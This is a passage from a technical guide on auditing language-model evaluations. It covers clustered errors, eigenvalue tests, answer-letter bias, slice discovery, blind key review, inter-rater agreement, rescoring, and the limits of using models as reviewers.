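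*KinyaMed* (2026) describes an extreme case, an evaluation set of 17,942 rows built from nine sentences. It argues that an error margin calculated from the rows predicts how the score would change with more rearrangements of the same nine sentences, while a user needs to know how it would change with nine different ones. The same distinction applies to a cluster of errors, since eight failed versions of one question are good evidence that the model has that fact wrong but almost no evidence that it is bad at founding dates in general.

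Analysts keep families together when they resample or shuffle. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, draws whole families at random instead of single items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a clustered standard error, which equals the ordinary one when items in a family are unrelated and treats each family as one observation when its items always agree. The clustered standard error becomes unreliable when there are few families. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared interval methods on simulated small evaluations with grouped questions. Of these, only a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each group was reliable at every sample size.

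### Searching the whole response table

An analyst can check whether any items in a response table tend to be right and wrong together, without proposing groups first. Ali did this in two ways. In one, each row of the table was one pass by the same model through all the questions. In the other, each row was a different model.

The test calculates the correlation between every pair of columns, then the eigenvalues of the resulting table. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the items' variation follows one common pattern. If no two items are correlated, every true eigenvalue is 1. If n items all correlate with each other at κ, the largest true eigenvalue is 1 + (n − 1) × κ, the same expression as in the design effect.

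With a limited number of rows, accidental correlations push some eigenvalues above 1. In large tables of unrelated items, the largest settles near

(1 + √γ)²,

where γ is the number of items divided by the number of rows. Llama-3-8B had 173 usable questions and 100 passes, so γ is 1.73 and the noise limit is 5.36. Only a larger eigenvalue counts as evidence that some items go together. These are five of the fifteen single-model runs:

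| Run | Questions | Noise limit | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, independent answers | 173 | 5.36 | 4.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, independent answers | 43 | 2.74 | 2.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, shared random seed | 41 | 2.69 | 10.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, shared prompt | 93 | 3.86 | 4.77 |
| Llama-3-8B, shared prompt | 264 | 6.89 | 11.31 |

None of the twelve runs with independent answers exceeded its limit. All three runs in which the questions of a pass shared something did.

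The random seed fixes the numbers that a program uses to pick each token. If every question in a pass has the same seed, a number that favours "B" favours it in every question, and the model gets the questions whose correct letter is B right in the same pass. The total score hardly changes, because the model loses on the other letters what it gains on B, so comparing scores between passes would not reveal the problem. In the shared-prompt runs, each pass put its own five worked examples in front of every question. Llama-3-8B tended to copy the letters of those examples. Qwen2.5-7B did not, but passes that shared an example still agreed with each other more than other passes did.

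An evaluation run only once, with one seed and one set of examples, can produce a cluster of errors unrelated to the subject of the questions. Giving each answer its own seed prevents some of these clusters, and repeating the run with different examples reveals the others.

The twelve negative results do not show that a model's knowledge gaps are scattered. A model knows the same things in every pass, so a gap cannot make its answers to two questions right in one pass and wrong in the next. Ali also kept only questions that the model got right in 5 to 95% of passes, which excludes self-consistent errors because they never vary. Finding what self-consistent errors have in common requires either a comparison between models or a direct count like the one above.

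### Answer letters and rotated options

To compare models, Ali had 24 of them answer 500 MMLU questions. The noise limit is not the right threshold here, because strong models get most questions right and weak ones get most wrong, which correlates all the questions. Ali therefore used item response theory to simulate models that differ in a single skill, and looked for eigenvalues larger than those in the simulations.

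The largest eigenvalue corresponded to overall skill. The second, at 49.9, was too large for the simulations that Ali considered adequate. A model's position on this second pattern rose with its share of "A" answers and fell with its share of "D" answers (correlation −0.90 for "D"), so the pattern may reflect a preference for certain answer letters rather than a body of knowledge that some models have and others lack.

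Letter preference can produce such a pattern without changing the total score. A model might guess on 200 four-option questions, with the right answers spread evenly over the letters, and choose A 90% of the time. It would get about 45 of the 50 questions keyed A right and about 5 of the other 150. Its total of about 50 is what any other way of guessing would be expected to give, but the results look like strong knowledge of one set of questions and a large gap in another.

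Rotating the options distinguishes a gap in knowledge from a preference for a particular letter. The analyst asks each question four times, moving every option one letter along each time, so that the correct answer appears once at each of A, B, C and D. An error pattern caused by a gap in knowledge stays with the question, while one caused by a letter preference stays with the letter. In Ali's data, the pattern followed the letter, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.64, and barely followed the question (−0.06 to 0.16).

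Most of the excess in the second eigenvalue came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" in 81% of its replies. Removing that model lowered the eigenvalue from 49.9 to 35.0, within the range of Ali's comparison simulation, though a smaller excess remained in later eigenvalues. Removing any other single model left the second eigenvalue between 47.1 and 52.4.

Ali then counted a question as right only if the model chose the correct option in all four orders. A model that guesses with fixed letter preferences passes with a probability equal to the product of its four letter probabilities, which is at most (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256. For the model that puts 90% on A, it is about 1 in 30,000. The rule also lowers the scores of models that aren't guessing. A model with an independent 90% chance of being right in each order passes only 66% of the time. In 23 of the 500 questions, some options,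 such as "both A and B", stopped making sense when they moved.

After this change, only one excess remained, and it was borderline significant. It disappeared when Ali kept only one model from each group of close relatives, and with further removals Ali traced it mainly to two pairs, Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B. It also disappeared without Llama-3.2-1B, or without the 217 questions on which some model had given an unreadable reply. So the data contain little sign of shared gaps in knowledge, but the test could easily have missed some, since it detected a second skill half as important as the first in only about a fifth of simulations.

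Small clusters are even harder to detect. In simulated tables for single models, Ali planted groups of nine related questions, and the test found them in at most a quarter of cases. This is because, by the eigenvalue formula, nine questions with a correlation of 0.1 give an eigenvalue of only 1.8, far below the noise, which reaches 5.36. A correlation of 0.025 across all 173 questions gives 5.3 before noise is added, and the test found such patterns every time. For the eight founding dates, the simple count is a much better tool.

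### Slice discovery

The count needs a proposed group, and when nobody has an idea of what the errors share, slice discovery can suggest one. Early methods such as *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) searched combinations of recorded properties, like age and occupation in census data. Newer ones also work where nobody has recorded any properties. For short items, the process would be:

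1. **Represent the items.** An embedding model turns each question into a list of numbers, so that similar questions end up close together. Alternatively, a language model labels each one with features such as topic, period and type of answer.
2. **Group them.** A program looks for regions, or combinations of labels, with many errors.
3. **Describe the groups.** A person or a model states what the members have in common.
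4. **Test the descriptions** on items that played no part in the first three steps.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) established much of this approach. The method groups examples by embedding, true label and model prediction together, which favours groups with the same kind of mistake. It then picks the phrase whose embedding best fits each group. The researchers built 1,235 tests from photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings, each with a known problem group. Domino found the group in 36% of them, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. In some tests, the problem group had many wrong labels. The method cannot distinguish such a group from one that reflects a weakness of the model, so a group it finds among short items could equally be a batch of wrong answer keys.

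Later papers differ on whether to group examples or label them first. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *HiBug2*, argue that groups made from embeddings often have no clear common feature. Their method has a GPT model label every image and then searches combinations of labels, dropping any with fewer than ten examples. Twenty yes/no features give 760 groups defined by two features and 9,120 defined by three. A one-in-a-thousand coincidence should therefore turn up about nine times among the three-feature groups.

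Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, also use embeddings, but they link each example to its nearest neighbours and choose the group that best combines high error with many internal links. On Domino's benchmark, 47 to 61% of the ten most typical members of their groups belonged to the known problem group, depending on the type of problem, compared with 36 to 53% for Domino. They also tried the method on medical images, driving scenes and toxic comments.

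Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, use a special kind of image classifier that first predicts describable features, such as a bird's size, and derives its answer from those. They can therefore group errors by the features that the classifier got wrong. The same measure, for one version of the classifier, came out as follows:

| Image set | CB-SLICE | Domino | HiBug2 |
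|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | 83% | 62% | 25% |
| Faces | 84% | 64% | 40% |
| Cats and dogs | 91% | 86% | 50% |
| Pairs of digits | 100% | 41% | 50% |

HiBug2 did worse than Domino on three of the four sets, so labelling first does not guarantee better groups. CB-SLICE needs a model built for the purpose, so it can't be used on ordinary language models.

There is little evidence on how well slice discovery works on text. *BehaviorBox* (2025) notes that it has been applied mainly to image classification and a few narrow language tasks, such as judging sentiment. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) added a human who confirms whether selected examples belong to a group. With 250 of 12,504 such labels, their best classifier recognised members of one group of online comments with 86% accuracy. However, the data were toxicity labels,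 and people had already defined the groups. These studies did not test whether the methods find the common cause of wrong names, dates and numbers.

The error rate of a discovered group is always too high, because the method chose the group for its errors. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) points out that a random handful of errors is also a "high-error group", even though its members have no common feature. A person asked to name a common feature will often think of one anyway. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) adds that a model that does badly on a discovered group often does fine on all the examples that fit the group's description. For example, a method might return 12 questions about Andean towns, eight of which the model got wrong, while the full evaluation contains 90 such questions with ten errors. The error rate is then 67% in the discovered group but 11% for the topic.

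### Changing only the suspected feature

A cluster that passes all these tests is still only an association, and its features may not cause the errors, as Repantis and colleagues' main experiment shows. They asked for codes hidden in linked tables and varied several properties of the task independently. When finding the code took three lookups instead of one, the error rate rose from 7.5% to 65%. Their procedure also confirmed the combination "three lookups with the tables written as running text", which had an error rate of 57.5%, compared with 29% for all other questions. Their figures imply an error rate of 72.5% for three lookups with normal tables, so running text, if anything, helped, although someone who saw only the confirmed combination might blame the formatting.

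Similarly, in Konforti and colleagues' study of bird pictures, a watery background did not fully explain why the classifier mistook some land birds for water birds. That was the obvious explanation because the classifier had been trained mostly on land birds on land and water birds on water, but it classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly. In one group of errors, it had also treated the bird as medium-sized, which in these data nearly always meant a water bird.

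To test whether a feature explains a cluster of errors, the analyst writes pairs of items that differ only in that feature and checks whether the errors occur with it. An example from Zhang and colleagues, who worked on the toxicity labels, would suit this test. They asked GPT-5 for a one-word answer to whether London or Montreal is further north, and it answered "Montreal". It also said that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. Both answers are wrong, and the suggested explanation is that the model associates cold places with the north.

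Two errors can't establish that the model uses climate to judge latitude, especially since the city it placed too far south is in western Europe both times. Replacing London with a Canadian city would change the continent along with the climate. A better test compares the model's answers to "Which is further north, Vancouver or Montreal?" and "Which is further north, Winnipeg or Montreal?" Vancouver and Winnipeg are both in Canada, at about 49° and 50° north, so the first city is the right answer each time, but Vancouver's winters are mild and Winnipeg's are severe. If the model relies on climate, it should get the Vancouver question wrong much more often. Each question should also appear with the cities in reverse order, in case the model tends to choose the second one.

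One pair proves little, because Vancouver and Winnipeg differ in fame as well as weather. With 40 pairs, such accidental differences should largely cancel out. The results might look like this:

| | Right on the cold version | Wrong on the cold version |
|---|---|---|
| **Right on the mild version** | 22 | 2 |
| **Wrong on the mild version** | 12 | 4 |

Only the 14 pairs with different results contain information about the effect of climate. If climate made no difference, the failure in each of these pairs would be equally likely to fall on either side. A split of 12 to 2 or more extreme, in either direction, would then have a probability of 1.3%. This calculation is called McNemar's exact test. It needs far fewer items than a comparison of two unrelated groups when most of the variation comes from factors the members of a pair share.

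Rotating answer options is also a matched-pair test, since only the letter changes. For letter counting, the analyst can write the same word with and without spaces between its letters, which mainly changes the tokens the model receives. The new items need checked answer keys, and the model should answer each item in a new conversation so that its first answer doesn't influence the second.

If the model fails equally often on both versions, the suspected feature is not the cause, even if the cluster was clear. The cause must be something both versions share, such as the wording of the template. If the errors disappear from both versions when the new items have independently checked keys, the original keys are the most likely cause, especially if they all came from one source.

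## Auditing a set of confident errors, step by step

Many confident errors belong to no cluster, so someone has to read them one at a time. In a hypothetical evaluation of 2,000 short items, the grader marks 1,800 replies right, an accuracy of 90%. The model stated at least 95% confidence in 1,740 of the replies marked right and in 60 of the 200 marked wrong. Those 60 are the confident errors to audit.

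### Fixing the rules before reading

The analyst first writes down the confidence threshold, including whether exactly 95% counts, and the categories reviewers may use. An analyst who does this later can move the threshold to exclude an awkward item, or fit the categories to the errors already read.

For each item, the key and the model's answer need separate verdicts. Ansari and colleagues gave each rejected physics answer a single label, and they labeled an item faulty if its question or key was wrong, even when the model was wrong too. The 12 model errors they found among 250 rejections are therefore a minimum.

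A trial run on a dozen other items shows whether the categories work. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), an audit of what alignment evaluations measure, began with a trial on two evaluations. The trial exposed two ambiguities in the scoring rules. Two coders then worked separately with fixed rules and had to support every score above zero with a quotation. They agreed on 92% of 88 scores.

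At this stage the analyst also draws a random 100 of the 1,740 confident answers marked right and shuffles them in with the 60 errors, because reviewers tend to find faults when they know that every item is suspected of having one.

### Reading the raw reply

Comparing the full reply with the answer that the grader extracted takes a minute, and it can settle an item before anyone checks a fact by revealing grading faults that the marks alone don't show. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) describes a tax task in LegalBench, a collection of legal tests, where the grading program deleted decimal points. A model answered $259,487.13, the program read 25,948,713, and the key was 259,487. Keeping the decimal point and fixing a second fault, which affected keys of zero, raised the number of accepted answers from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91 for three models.

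Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) had a similar problem in *Auditing the Audit*. Their program could extract an answer from only 44% of one model's replies to TruthfulQA, and it counted the other 56% as wrong. A good record of such a failure includes the prompt, the raw reply, what the program extracted, and the effect on the score, as in the examples in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026).

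In the invented evaluation, this step shows that the grader rejected nine correct replies.

### Checking the key against independent sources

For the other 51 errors, someone has to find the right answer, and the sources they use should not share an origin with the key. If the key for a town's founding date came from an encyclopedia, the founding decree would provide new evidence, but ten websites that copied the encyclopedia would not.

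The same applies to answer keys that a program calculated. Xiao and Cai reran the code behind OpenExempt, a test on protecting a debtor's property from creditors, and it reproduced every published value, including amounts that contradicted other parts of the same key. Reproducing a key with the code that made it shows only that the code gives the same output each time.

The reviewer should save both the verdict and the passage that settles the question, so that others can dispute the reviewer's reading without repeating the search.

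### Two reviewers who do not know which answer is the key

A reviewer who knows which answer is official will tend to defend it, and one who knows which answer came from a strong model may defer to the model. To limit both biases, two reviewers work separately, and each answers the question from the sources before seeing any candidate answers. Each reviewer then sees the key and the model's answer, unlabelled and in random order. If the grader marked the model's answer right, the two are the same, and showing only one candidate would reveal that the grader had accepted it. The analyst therefore adds a plausible wrong answer as the second candidate.

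*HEART-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models choose what a given character would do, had three experts each answer 176 questions without seeing the key. All three chose the keyed option on 157 questions, and two of the three chose it on the other 19. A fourth expert then compared the keyed option with the alternatives on those 19 and approved every key. *MuseBench* (2026), which tests understanding of film and other audiovisual art, had two experts independently answer each of 320 questions and measured their agreement before anyone settled the disputes. The review changed 17 keys, about 5%.

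*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of mathematical questions, used a less strict process. Many contributors revised their questions, and sometimes their answers, after seeing how models had replied. Some of these changes must have corrected real mistakes, but a contributor can also be persuaded by a fluent but wrong derivation. As a compromise, reviewers can commit to an approach early. For two of their six physics sets, Ansari and colleagues asked experts to outline their own solution before reading the official one.

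**Measuring agreement.** Two reviewers agree on some items by chance, and a statistic called kappa allows for this. *LaoBench* (2025) gives the formula:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For *LaoBench*, a test in the Lao language, three annotators chose the correct answers to 500 questions with a kappa of 0.87.

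Reviewers agree much less about the cause of an error. When two of Ansari's reviewers judged the same physics answer, they gave it the same label 71% of the time. If each used the three labels in the proportions of the final result (57% faulty item, 38% grader, 5% model), they would agree by chance on 47% of answers, so kappa would be about 0.46. Agreement is lower than in *LaoBench* partly because all of Ansari's items were disputed, whereas *LaoBench* drew a sample of its questions.

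Kappa is harder to interpret when faults are rare. Suppose two reviewers each flag 2 of 100 items as faulty, and only one item is on both lists. They agree on 98% of the items, but kappa is only 0.49. The table of verdicts is more informative here than either figure.

**Keeping an "undecided" category.** A third reviewer takes the items on which the first two disagree. If the sources conflict or the evidence runs out, the item stays undecided, since a forced choice would only record the reviewer's leanings. The audit of the 60 errors might end like this:

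| Finding | Items |
|---|---|
| Grader rejected a correct reply | 9 |
| Key false, model right | 18 |
| Question ambiguous, model's answer defensible | 6 |
| Model wrong | 24 |
| Undecided | 3 |

The model was right on 33 of the 60, which raises its number of correct answers to 1,833 and its accuracy to 91.7%. Counting the three undecided items as correct would raise its accuracy to 91.8%.

### Rerunning the remaining errors

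The 24 real errors may have different causes, and new samples help tell those causes apart. The analyst asks each question 20 times in new conversations, with a different random seed each time, and repeats this with several rewordings. The share of samples that agree is the second confidence measure. If the items have answer options, the analyst also rotates their order.

| Result | Items | Likely cause |
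|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer nearly every time, in every wording | 11 | Learned falsehood, or a guess that training has sharpened |
| Several different answers | 8 | Guess, with a stated confidence that was too high |
| Right answer in most samples, or in most other wordings | 5 | Known fact that the first prompt obscured, or a slip |

The original reply should not count towards the agreement, because the analyst chose the item for having a wrong reply. A model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time will still sometimes get it wrong, and rerunning only the errors will make the model look as if it had improved. The new replies also cannot replace the old ones in the score, because that would correct some unlucky errors but keep all the lucky right answers. Rerunning the 100 sampled right answers too shows how much agreement is normal for this model.

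### Tracing an answer to the training text

The model may have picked up the repeated wrong answers from its training text. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that can partly check this for the OLMo models, whose training text is public. The tool highlights every passage of a reply that appears word for word in the trillions of tokens of training text and shows the documents it came from. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical reply of 450 tokens. One suggested use is fact checking, since the user can read the source documents.

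This method works poorly on short answers, because a year such as 1961 appears in a vast number of documents, nearly all of them about something else. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes a reimplementation that tries to limit chance matches by ignoring passages of fewer than four tokens and keeping only the rarest of the rest, about one for every 20 tokens of the reply. The four-token minimum would discard many one-word answers. The paper also notes that OLMoTrace merges overlapping matches, so a highlighted passage may not appear in full anywhere in the training text.

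*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgements by a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Of the copied tokens, 86% were in the model's reasoning and about 1% in its final decision. The decision's share would be small in any case because a decision is only a few words long, which also leaves little text to trace.

The tool also misses paraphrased text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the match, so long passages broke into short pieces that many documents share.

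For a short item, it makes more sense to count the documents that give the wrong answer for the subject, such as the false year for the town, and compare that with the number that give the true year. A large majority for the false year would support the explanation that the model learned a falsehood, though it would not prove that those documents caused the error. The training text of most commercial models is secret, so a web search is the only substitute.

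### Rescoring

Once the causes are clear, the analyst corrects the keys and the grader and rescores the stored replies. A corrected key applies to every model in the evaluation and to every reply, including those marked right. Xiao and Cai separate corrections that allow rescoring from those that need new replies. The stored replies can be rescored if only the key or the grader changes, because the question is still the same, but the model has to answer again if the wording changes.

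They also count gains and losses separately. In RuleArena Tax, a set of 300 tax calculations, the program that produced the answer keys omitted the rule that a negative subtotal becomes zero. Restoring the rule changed 27 keys. Haiku 5.5, one of the tested models, went from 209 to 224 accepted answers, with 16 gains and one loss. The lost answer had matched the false key only because the model's other calculations happened to lead to the same number.

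Removing items changes the score too, so Xiao and Cai ask for the number of items before and after any removal. For example, the official program for ConditionalQA, a test on policy documents, silently skipped any question whose answer was missing from a model's results file. Gemma 4 31B scored 58.0% on the 232 questions that remained, but 47.2% with all 285 counted.

Corrections can introduce new faults. While repairing their program, Li and colleagues switched to a method that covered only a model's most likely tokens. When the answer was not among them, the measured effect of every change to the question became exactly zero. The fault did not show in the summary figures, and they found it only by inspecting individual probabilities after the rerun. The analyst should therefore read a few dozen rescored replies, including some whose marks did not change.

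Another option is to leave the answer keys unchanged for now. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on data analysis, finalized its scoring program before an expert review. The experts' majority view differed from 5 of 60 labels. The study flagged these disagreements but revised none of the labels, so its published scores remained comparable.

### Why items marked right need review too

So far, the audit could only raise the model's score. Correct answers that were marked wrong because of a false key are now marked right, but nobody has looked for items where the model and the key share a mistake. Many published reviews have this gap, including the key check by McGee and colleagues and the last review in *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, which covered only questions that no model had solved.

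Suppose the reviewers find that the model and the key are both wrong on two of the 100 sampled answers marked right. That is 2%, and 2% of 1,740 is about 35. The estimated number of right answers falls from 1,833 to 1,798, and accuracy falls from 91.7% to 89.9%, slightly below its starting value.

Two cases are too few for a precise estimate. The exact 95% interval for 2 in 100 runs from 0.2 to 7.0%, which means roughly 4 to 120 hidden errors and an accuracy between 85.5 and 91.4%. With a sample this small, the rise to 91.7% could be mostly real or more than cancelled out by hidden errors. If the reviewers read 400 items and found eight such cases, the interval would narrow to between 15 and 68 hidden errors.

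The hidden errors also affect calibration. If the model's mean confidence on its 1,800 confident answers was 98%, a calibrated model would make 36 errors. After a review of the listed errors alone, at most 27 remain, and the model looks slightly underconfident. Adding the 35 hidden errors brings the total up to 62, and the model looks overconfident. That total is close to the original 60, but 35 of the errors were not on the original list.

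Reviewers can use their time better by reading more of the items on which other strong models contradict the shared answer. If 90 of the 1,740 items are of this kind, the reviewers read all 90 and a random 100 of the other 1,650, and the analyst scales up only the count from the random sample. The 140 unsure errors and the 60 unsure right answers need their own small samples, since the figures above assume the grader marked all of them correctly.

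### Models as reviewers

A language model can read all 1,740 items in the time a person needs for a few. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, used one to review 612 keys of medical exam questions. They shuffled the groups and hid the tested models' answers, although the reviewing model could see the key. A second review then defended each flagged key:

| Questions | Number | Flagged at first | Still flagged |
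|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models disagreed with the key or each other | 445 | 68 | 60 |
| All twelve models wrong | 107 | 68 | 65 |
| All twelve models right | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 65 upheld flags on questions every model had missed, the review classed only 18 as wrong keys. One key was outdated, 22 questions had a defensible alternative answer, and 24 were ambiguous.

The third row shows that the reviewing model did not flag questions at random, but it is weaker evidence that these keys are sound. Zero flags in 60 is compatible with a flagging rate of up to 6%, and the reviewing model cannot flag an error that it shares with the other twelve models. The paper describes the audit as model-based and releases the flagged questions for clinicians to check.

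**Measuring what a model misses.** To learn from a model's flags how many items are really faulty, the analyst needs its error rates. Let r be the share of faulty items that it flags, f the share of sound items that it flags, and θ the true share of faulty items. The share it flags overall is s = rθ + f(1 − θ), and therefore

θ = (s − f) / (r − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction. Suppose a model flags 3% of the 1,740 items, and it flags 60% of faulty items (r) and 1% of sound ones (f). Then an estimated 3.4% of the items are faulty, or about 59. If f is really 2%, the estimate drops to 30 items. When faults are rare, the estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate f, which takes hundreds of human labels to measure.

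*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that the correction fails if the model's error rates differ between the calibration items and the audited ones. Guo observed this on photographs, counting an image as mislabelled only when two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, agreed that it was. Together they caught 68% of the wrong labels on images that other classifiers had failed, 47% on random images, and one of the 14 that a person found in ImageNet-A. Correcting their flags with error rates from other image sets gave an estimate that 0 to 3% of ImageNet-A was mislabelled, while the person's count was 10%.

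People also miss faults. When Guo mixed in images with known true labels, the same annotator overlooked 4 of 14 wrong labels. Correcting for such misses raised one estimate of the share of mislabelled images from 41% to 57%. A few such control items belong in any review, whoever reads the items.

The most dependable design is for people to read every item the model flags and a random sample of the rest. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), on using AI labels in economics, explains that misses are harder to count than false alarms because they are scattered through the large group of unflagged items, while false alarms are all in the small flagged group. If 2% of items are faulty and the model misses 40% of them, a random sample of 250 unflagged items will contain about two misses.

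A human check of a model that grades replies should cover both acceptances and rejections. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave an expert 25 replies that their grader had accepted and 25 that it had rejected. The expert fully agreed with 49 of the 50 verdicts and called one acceptance borderline, because the reply mentioned only DNA damage in general and the answer key specified breaks in both strands.

Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrate less accurate models, especially those from the same provider, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. In an audit, a reviewing model that shares errors with the model under test will inflate that model's score in two ways. If it shares 8 of the 24 real errors, it will call the correct keys for those 8 items wrong, raising the number of excused errors from 33 to 41. It will also miss any hidden errors it shares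 among the items marked right.

A reviewer from another company may share the errors too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by a different kind of judging model. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring error rates against trusted answers for each pair of judge and tested model.

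Models are also unreliable at repairing items. In *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026), three models rewrote flawed TruthfulQA questions after being told what the flaws were. The share of questions with at least two flaws fell from 97% to between 64 and 68%, but an automatic check found new flaws in 56 to 68% of the rewrites. A person should approve every change to a question or answer key.

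### What the report of an audit should contain

Readers need enough detail to dispute a single verdict and to recalculate the score without it:

- the threshold, categories and sampling plan, when the analyst fixed them, and every later departure from them
- how many items each group contained and how many the reviewers read, including items marked right
- who the reviewers were, which models helped, what each could see, and how often they agreed before discussion
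- for every reviewed item, the question, raw reply, extracted answer, old key, source, verdicts and reasons
- the score before and after, with gains and losses separate, undecided items counted both ways, and an interval for the errors still hidden
- the versions of the model, prompt and grader, together with the stored replies

Departures from the plan limit the claims. After Li and colleagues dropped a planned human check, they renamed their main measure and withdrew the claims that had depended on the check. Xiao and Cai state that the models reviewing their proposed corrections could see what the corrections were, and that unflagged records may still be wrong.

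If evaluators publish corrected keys, future models may train on them. Evaluators can reduce this risk by publishing only the counts and a few retired items and giving the full records to outside reviewers on request, but other readers then cannot check the remaining verdicts.
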